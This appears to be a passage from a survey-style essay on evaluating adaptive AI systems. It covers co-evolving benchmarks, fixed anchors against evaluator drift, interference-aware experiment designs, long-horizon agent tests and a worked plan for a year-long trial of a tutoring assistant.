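A benchmark built from some agents' failures may be unfairly hard for those agents. Wang and colleagues therefore used only three of their five agents to guide the rewriting and held out the other two. From the original tasks to the fourth round, the three lost 31 to 35 points, while the held-out agents lost 24 and 27. But nearly all of the difference arose in the first rewrite, when the three also had higher starting scores and so more points to lose. After that, both groups fell by about 13 points. GPT-5.5, one of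 the held-out agents, wasn't completely independent of the benchmark, because the same model wrote the new tasks and verifiers.

The harder benchmark didn't separate the agents' overall scores more clearly. The gap between best and worst was 21 points on the original tasks and 9.6 in the fourth round. Wang and colleagues report that their measure of informativeness rose by 20.8 points to 69.7. For a task with average score p, this measure is

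100 × 4p(1 − p)

The measure is highest, at 100, when p is 0.5, even if all five agents score exactly 0.5 and the task doesn't distinguish them. The rewritten tasks do reveal more about particular programs, where the agents' rankings sometimes reverse.

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the test fixed while the agent changes. A language model acts as a researcher and has 24 hours to improve a weaker agent. The researcher can retrain the agent's model and rewrite its harness, the software around the model. During development, the researcher can study one set of tasks in detail but sees only the agent's scores on a second set. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on a third set.

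The best researcher, GPT-6 Astra, raised the average score from 1.1% to 31.2%, closing 83% of the gap to a reference system that scored 37.4%. In runs that improved the agent, the first new version typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain, and later rounds added little. The test stayed the same, so a stricter evaluator can't have caused this slowdown.

CoEvoBench also measures what happens when a model and its harness adapt to each other. In one run, retraining let the agent solve five more tasks than the original model. After the researcher rewrote the harness, the retrained model solved four fewer tasks than the original model. Retraining it for the new harness produced a gain of four. Across 35 systems, replacing the researcher's harness with the reference harness cut the retrained models' average score from 19.8% to 2.6%, although the reference harness improved a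 standard model's score. Shen expected this kind of mismatch when developers update a model and its harness separately.

| Project | What changes | What stays fixed | What a lower score can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents and evaluators | The anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators | Worse agents or, after a replacement, a stricter evaluator |
| CUA-SEE | Tasks and verifiers | The five agents and the procedure for checking verifiers | Harder tasks or stricter verifiers |
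| CoEvoBench | The agent's model and harness | Test tasks, scoring and development time | A worse agent |

The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu et al., 2026) defines co-evolution as a process in which at least two parts adapt and keep reshaping each other's development. By this definition, CUA-SEE co-evolves its tasks with its verifiers but not with the agents, and CoEvoBench's evaluator doesn't co-evolve with anything. Only the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes both the system and its evaluator, so it needs an anchor most.

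### What an anchor leaves out

An anchor only prevents drift that affects the cases in it. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search had the highest accuracy on held-out human-written papers, 88%, but was by far the most generous to AI-written ones. Testing it on more human-written papers would not have revealed this. Researchers could ask people to review a sample of AI-written papers and add the reviewed papers to the anchor. They would have to add new ones as the AI writers changed, and keep the old ones for comparison.

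An anchor also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck, as it was for identical models on Chatbot Arena. If ten challengers are each right 80% of the time, the best score on 100 papers will be about 6 points too high on average, and the cautious estimate doesn't correct for this. Iacob and colleagues avoid reporting these inflated scores by testing the selected reviewers on 100 other papers. But the search keeps using the same anchor to choose reviewers.

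Even a perfect score would only mean that a reviewer reproduced the original human decisions, including the mistaken ones. In the July post, Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits the evaluator to what the trusted answers can measure. They propose adding other goals and using the anchor only as a guardrail. The corrected reviewer is an early example. The correction lowered its accuracy by 4 points but made it treat AI-written and human-written papers more alike. The anchor can measure the lost accuracy, but researchers need other evidence to decide whether the trade was worth it.

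## Evaluating the whole feedback loop

Researchers can use an anchor to check whether an evaluator has drifted, but they need other evidence to learn how a system, its users and its evaluators respond to one another. Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI mathematics tutor that offers a hint after two wrong answers. Some pupils learn to type two wrong answers straight away to get the hint. The tutor's developer then changes it to ignore answers that arrive too quickly. Meanwhile, teachers notice that homework has improved and set harder exercises. Testing the tutor on last year's homework would not show any of these changes.

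Trivedi and colleagues call an evaluation *dynamic* if the test distribution depends on the policy because others adapt to it. The score is then

score(π) = μ(π; D_π)

where D_π is the distribution that results once pupils, teachers and other software have responded to the policy π. This score describes the coupled system rather than π alone. A long test isn't necessarily dynamic. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) exclude scripted conversations in which the author fixed the later turns in advance, however many turns there are.

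### Choosing how others respond

Evaluators first have to choose who responds to the system. The options Trivedi and colleagues describe include simulated people, real participants who return for several sessions, and attackers that learn from each attempt. Evaluators can also reweight old logs to estimate how a different policy would have performed, but a log can't contain responses that the old policy never provoked. Simulated pupils cost less than real ones, but an assistant may score well just because it suits one simulator, so Xuan and colleagues recommend checking whether the conclusions hold with other simulators and judges.

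The evaluators must also decide how far the two sides model each other. Here are invented results for two assistants, showing the percentage of exercises that pupils solve for themselves:

| How far the adaptation goes | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils behave as they did before | 70 | 65 |
| Pupils learn to trigger hints | 50 | 62 |
| The assistant learns to detect this | 60 | 63 |

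A wins only if the test ends before the pupils adapt. In principle, the pupils and the system could keep adapting to each other forever, so the evaluators have to stop somewhere. They can at least check whether one more step would change the verdict.

Evaluators also have to choose when to take the score. They could wait for an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, but there may be several. Suppose pupils copy the assistant's answers whenever more than 40% of their class did so the week before. If 30% of a class copies in the first week, nobody will in the second, whereas if 50% copies, everyone will. The same assistant can therefore get two very different scores, depending on how a teacher introduces it, and the average describes neither class. A class may also take years to settle, in which case a school would learn more from the score after one year.

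Finally, the evaluators need to compare the two assistants fairly. They can't give both the same questions throughout, as they would in a static test, because each assistant changes what its pupils do. They can instead give both the same starting population, the same rules for how that population responds and the same amount of time, and repeat the test from many random starts. Trivedi and colleagues regard a single run as a demonstration rather than a measurement. They know of no existing method that meets all of these requirements together.

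### Which version does a result describe?

The assistant may change as much as its pupils during a school year. Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, distinguish three things that a record of results could describe:

- A *frozen instance* is one version, whose procedure and trained parameters stay fixed throughout the evaluation.
- A *pre-specified adaptive procedure* is a system together with a rule for updating it, which its developers fix before they see the results. The versions can change as long as the rule doesn't.
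- An *ad-hoc development process* includes whatever changes the developers decide to make along the way.

Suppose the tutoring company retrains its assistant every month under a written rule, and measures pupils' progress on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Month | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September | First version | 60 |
| October | Scheduled retraining | 64 |
| November | Scheduled retraining | 66 |
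| December | Scheduled retraining | 58 |
| January | Engineers replaced the retraining rule | 70 |

The September score is evidence only about the first version. It doesn't show that monthly retraining is safe, since the December version came from the same rule and did worse. The first four scores, including December's, are the original rule's record. January's 70 is the first result for a new rule, so it doesn't belong in that record. The average of all five, 63.6, describes what the company delivered over five months. It doesn't show how either rule would do without engineers ready to intervene, or how well the January version would do if a school bought it and left it unchanged.

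Some results also depend on several versions. A pupil's exam result in June, for example, depends on every version she used. But if teachers mark an explanation from the September version in November, after the company has retired that version, the mark still applies only to that version.

Liu and Chen describe a share-trading system that had this problem. Over a year, AI agents made most of the changes to its code under human direction. The system did badly in the spring and then gained 15.2% from July to September. Liu and Chen can't show that the gain came from either the model recovering from a difficult market or a successful repair, because the records don't link every recommendation to the version that made it. The operator also sometimes replaced the recommended shares.

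One proposal is to give each recommendation an identifier that links to permanent copies of the code, settings and data behind it, with a separate link to the trade that followed. The records would show which version produced each recommendation, but not whether another version would have done better. The proposal comes from a single case, and nobody has tested whether it improves diagnosis.

### Experiments that include the feedback

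An ordinary A/B test assigns people to versions individually and assumes that one person's version doesn't affect another's results. If it does, the difference between the groups can be misleading. Evaluators can use several other designs, each of which measures a slightly different effect.

One method is to randomise whole groups, such as schools or cities. This measures the effect of giving everyone in a group the new version, including their effects on each other. It works best if the groups have little contact. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports a test of this method at Airbnb, a site for renting accommodation. A listing that becomes cheaper can take bookings from its neighbours, so a price cut may look more effective in a test than it would be if every listing had it. The researchers grouped similar listings, then ran one experiment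 that randomised individual listings and another that randomised whole groups. They estimated that interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect in the individual experiment, so an apparent gain of 10 bookings would really be about 6.7. They treat this estimate of the bias as a lower bound, presumably because listings in different groups still compete.

Group randomisation makes results less precise. In simulations of an online marketplace, *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) found that it significantly reduced bias but greatly increased the variance of the estimates. Pupils in the same school tend to have similar results, so each extra pupil adds less information. If n pupils are in schools of m pupils each, and a share ρ of the variation in results lies between schools, the pupils provide about as much information as

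n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

pupils assigned individually. For 3,000 pupils in 30 schools of 100, with ρ at 0.15, that is only 189.

Another design, the *switchback*, alternates versions over time. Researchers in the 1930s and 1940s used it to compare diets for dairy cows, and a company can use it to test prices in a whole city. Only one version runs at a time, so one group can't take customers from another. The design measures the effect of giving everyone a version for one period. Its weakness is *carry-over*, the effect of an earlier version on later results.

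Suppose a new recommender adds 10 minutes of listening on the day it runs and 4 more the next day. If it ran permanently, it would add 14 minutes a day. But if engineers alternate it daily with the old one, listening rises by 10 minutes on the new recommender's days and by 4 on the old one's, so the measured effect is only 6 minutes. If they alternate weekly, the delayed effect distorts only the first day after each switch, and the measured effect is 12.9 minutes. Discarding that day gives the correct 14.

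*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyses this remedy, which it calls a burn-in period. In its model, the error of a standard switchback with T time periods can't shrink faster than 1/∛T, so halving it takes at least eight times as much data. Longer periods reduce carry-over but leave fewer switches to average over. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of experiments to find out how long carry-over lasts.

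Switchbacks are a poor way to study learning, because a pupil who learns fractions with the assistant still knows them when it is switched off. METR's first trial of coding assistants had the same limitation, because each developer worked both with and without AI.

To study slow changes, a company can keep a random group on the old version for months or years. Comparing this *long-term control group* with everyone else measures the total effect of everything the company changed, but does not show which change mattered. Google's tests of search ads kept groups apart in a similar way. Spillover can still bias the comparison, for instance if control users pick up habits from friends. Carry-over can too, because both groups bring habits from before the split. If the old version drives away its least patient users, it will also look better than it is, because the more patient ones remain.

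In a *staged release*, groups receive the system on different dates, ideally in random order. Evaluators can then compare groups that have had the system for one month, two months and so on with groups that don't have it yet. Groups still waiting may change in anticipation, and the comparison ends once everyone has the system. If four groups of schools start in September, November, January and March, evaluators can measure effects over six months at most.

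The evaluators also need to compare schools that have just started using the assistant with schools that haven't started yet, rather than with schools that started earlier. Suppose the assistant adds 2 points to pupils' scores every month. In March, the schools that have just started and the schools that started in September both gain 2 points, so comparing their gains would suggest that the assistant had no effect. The study of pull requests at a software company also compared developers who had started using AI with developers who hadn't yet, but their starting dates weren't assigned at random, so those who started early may have differed in other ways.

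### When a long task is harder than its parts

Experiments with people are slow, so developers also test how AI agents behave over long tasks. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, but some of this fall is just arithmetic. If an agent completes each of ten stages 95% of the time, and the stages are independent, it should complete all ten with probability

0.95¹⁰ = 59.9%

If it actually succeeds 40% of the time, that is about 20 percentage points below the prediction. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, call a gap of this kind the *horizon residual*. They measure it as a logarithm:

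log(predicted / observed) = log(0.599 / 0.40) = 0.40

A positive value on their scale means that the agent did worse than predicted, whereas a simple subtraction gives −20 points.

To predict success on the long task fairly, the evaluators start the same agent at each stage with the earlier stages already complete, then multiply the success rates. The agent needs comparable information and resources in the short tests and the long task. If each short test states the goal of its stage but the long task doesn't, the residual may only reflect the agent having less guidance on the long task.

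The evaluators also have to multiply completion rates within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose the agent completes 100% of stages in half of the tasks and 90% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the correct prediction is (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or 67.4%, instead of the 59.9% that the overall average gives (0.95¹⁰).

If the stages match, a residual of −20 points shows that doing them in sequence is harder than doing them separately, but not why. The agent might make small early mistakes that cause trouble later, lose track of its goal, or get distracted by its long record of earlier work. Comparing success rates stage by stage can show where the problem appears, but a failure at stage seven may come from a mistake at stage two.

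To find the cause, the evaluators have to change one thing at a time. They could clear the agent's conversation history but leave its files alone, or correct the files but leave the history. Without such an experiment, they can mistake a correlation for a cause. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software projects in which none of the 71 runs that compressed their history succeeded, while 8.9% of the others did. Compression may have caused the failures, or the agents may have needed it mainly in runs that were already going badly.

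### Changing the environment on purpose

Researchers can also change the environment themselves while an agent works. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had agents book clinic appointments in simulated software. After an agent had seen a session's location, the software changed the location without announcing it. The researchers varied what the agent saw just before it confirmed the booking.

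| What Claude Opus 5 saw before confirming | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The new location | 15 of 16 |

In a second task, the agents approved insurance claims after a policy limit had changed. Opus 5 rechecked the limit without help and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right without help and nine of ten when it saw the current policy again. A model's success in one changing environment can therefore be a poor guide to its success in another. Because the information changed in every condition, these results measure how much showing the update helped, not how much the change itself reduced success.

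An agent may also fail a test like this because the test is flawed. If the location changes before the agent first looks at it, the agent never has outdated information. Kadu and colleagues therefore checked beforehand that each change happened at the right time and that the task was still possible. Their checks on the records afterwards were less reliable, catching 25 of 39 corrupted records that came from an outside source, while simple log checks caught four.

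Other tests change the environment between tasks. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) start with a simulated online shop and use a language model to add features, combine tools and then remove some. They produced 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks, and tested five models on one sequence of four versions. These are the success rates of two models without memory of earlier tasks:

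| Version of the shop | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.4% | 52.9% |
| New features | 64.6% | 51.7% |
| Combined tools | 77.1% | 49.0% |
| Some tools removed | 45.4% | 46.2% |

The five models showed no consistent pattern, and giving them records of earlier tasks didn't consistently help. Each version had its own 15 tasks, so the differences may partly reflect task difficulty. A model without memory keeps nothing from earlier tasks that it would need to unlearn, so these two columns can't show how well it adapts to change.

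In both projects, the researchers chose the changes, but an agent can also change the conditions it will face later. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same system could fix when it started from correct code.

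An agent that copes well with imposed change may still create problems for itself. To test whether its own changes are to blame, engineers could let one agent work normally, record every change it makes to the software, and then give a second agent the same changes at the same points. If the second agent does just as badly, the changes themselves are hard to work with. If it does better, the first agent's trouble may come from something else, such as its memory of how it made them.

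### A year-long trial of a tutoring assistant

Here is how evaluators could combine these methods for the tutoring assistant. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | What the evaluators decide before the trial |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The assistant, its update process, pupils aged 12 to 13, their mathematics teachers and the homework they set. Other chatbots are part of the environment, and pupils report using them. |
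| Groups | 90 schools, assigned at random in equal numbers to no assistant, the September version all year, or a version that updates monthly |
| Update rule | Monthly retraining with a written rule for choosing data and scoring answers. The company records any other change as the start of a new procedure. |
| Fixed anchor | 300 pupils' answers that teachers marked before the trial. The company never trains on them, and every update has to mark them at least as accurately as the September version did. |
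| Outcomes | Written tests without the assistant in September, December, March and June, and again the following September |
| Review dates | After the December, March and June tests |
| Stopping conditions | Clear evidence that pupils are learning less than those without the assistant, a serious safety incident, or missing test results for more than 15% of pupils in any group |

The written tests matter most. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a joint score for a person and an AI system can miss what the person is learning. Suppose the June results are as follows:

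| Group | Score with the assistant | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 60 |
| September version | 80 | 63 |
| Monthly updates | 88 | 61 |

Pupils who used the updated assistant learned less than those who used the original, perhaps because the updated version gave away more of the answers. If the company looked only at pupils' scores while they were using the assistant, it would conclude that the updates had helped. Without the frozen version for comparison, the evaluators would see only that the updating assistant did slightly better than no assistant, and would miss that its updates had made it worse. The test after the summer shows whether any difference lasts.

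The boundary includes teachers because giving pupils an assistant might lead teachers to explain less, or to use the time they save to help those who are struggling. Randomising schools keeps most of these effects within one group. Pupils might still share accounts with friends elsewhere, so the evaluators should count logins from outside each school.

With 30 schools of 100 pupils in each group, and the same variation between schools as before, the 95% interval for a difference between two groups would extend about 0.2 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Adjusting for September test scores would narrow it by accounting for differences that already existed. Reviewing the results three times raises the chance of a false alarm. If each review had a 5% chance of stopping a harmless assistant, the chance of stopping it at some point in the trial could be up to about 14%. The evaluators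 could require stronger evidence at each review, or accept the extra false alarms because pausing the assistant does less harm than letting pupils lose a year of mathematics.

If a review stops the trial, the company should withdraw the assistant, but the schools should still give the remaining tests. Otherwise nobody will find out whether the pupils recover.

### Cost, comparison and responsibility

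A trial like this may be too expensive and take too long. The company will have released many new versions by the time it ends. Those releases are a serious problem for a trial of a frozen version, but less so for a trial of an update procedure, because the results remain relevant as long as the company keeps the procedure. They become weaker evidence if updates start to produce a very different kind of assistant.

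Many systems don't need such a trial. Xuan and colleagues recommend interactive evaluation only when the claim depends on interaction. A company that claims its assistant marks algebra correctly can use a static test. If it claims that pupils learn more over a year, it has to measure what they learn. Even then, it can first use static tests and short trials to eliminate weak candidates.

Another objection is that results from different trials are hard to compare. One assistant may do better because its pupils had keener teachers, or because the evaluators allowed more attempts at each exercise. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the full protocol and using the same anchor and written tests. Some of the disagreement that remains will be informative. If one assistant is better for confident pupils and the other for pupils who are behind, schools need to know that, and a single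 ranking would hide it.

If scores fall because pupils copied answers, responsibility is harder to assign. The company can blame the pupils, the school can blame the company, and both can blame the evaluators for approving the assistant. If schools with the assistant do worse than schools without it in a randomised trial, then introducing it caused the loss, through copying. But the trial can't show who should have prevented the loss. The plan should therefore name, before the trial starts, who can change the assistant, who keeps the records of each version and who has the power to stop the trial.

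### Choosing a framing

An experiment on the whole feedback loop measures what happened, but its results don't necessarily apply to an untried policy. To predict the effects of such a policy, evaluators need a model of how people respond, such as an equilibrium analysis. They may also need to decide whose preferences count, or to update the evaluator during the trial. These approaches can be combined because each holds different things fixed.

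| Framing | What it holds fixed | Data it needs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium analysis | The rule by which people respond to each policy | Responses to several deployed policies | People's responses change before the system settles, or it settles somewhere harmful |
| Changing preferences | The possible states of mind, the meaning of inaction and the choice of whose judgement counts | People's judgements before and after the system influences them | The verdict depends on a disputed choice of judge or baseline |
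| Updated evaluator | The anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators | Trusted answers, and scores from old and new evaluators on the same cases | The evaluator drifts on cases that the anchor leaves out |
| Whole-loop experiment | The assignment of groups, the outcome measures and any declared update rule | Results from many separate groups over months or years | Spillover or dropout biases the comparison, or the results don't apply elsewhere |
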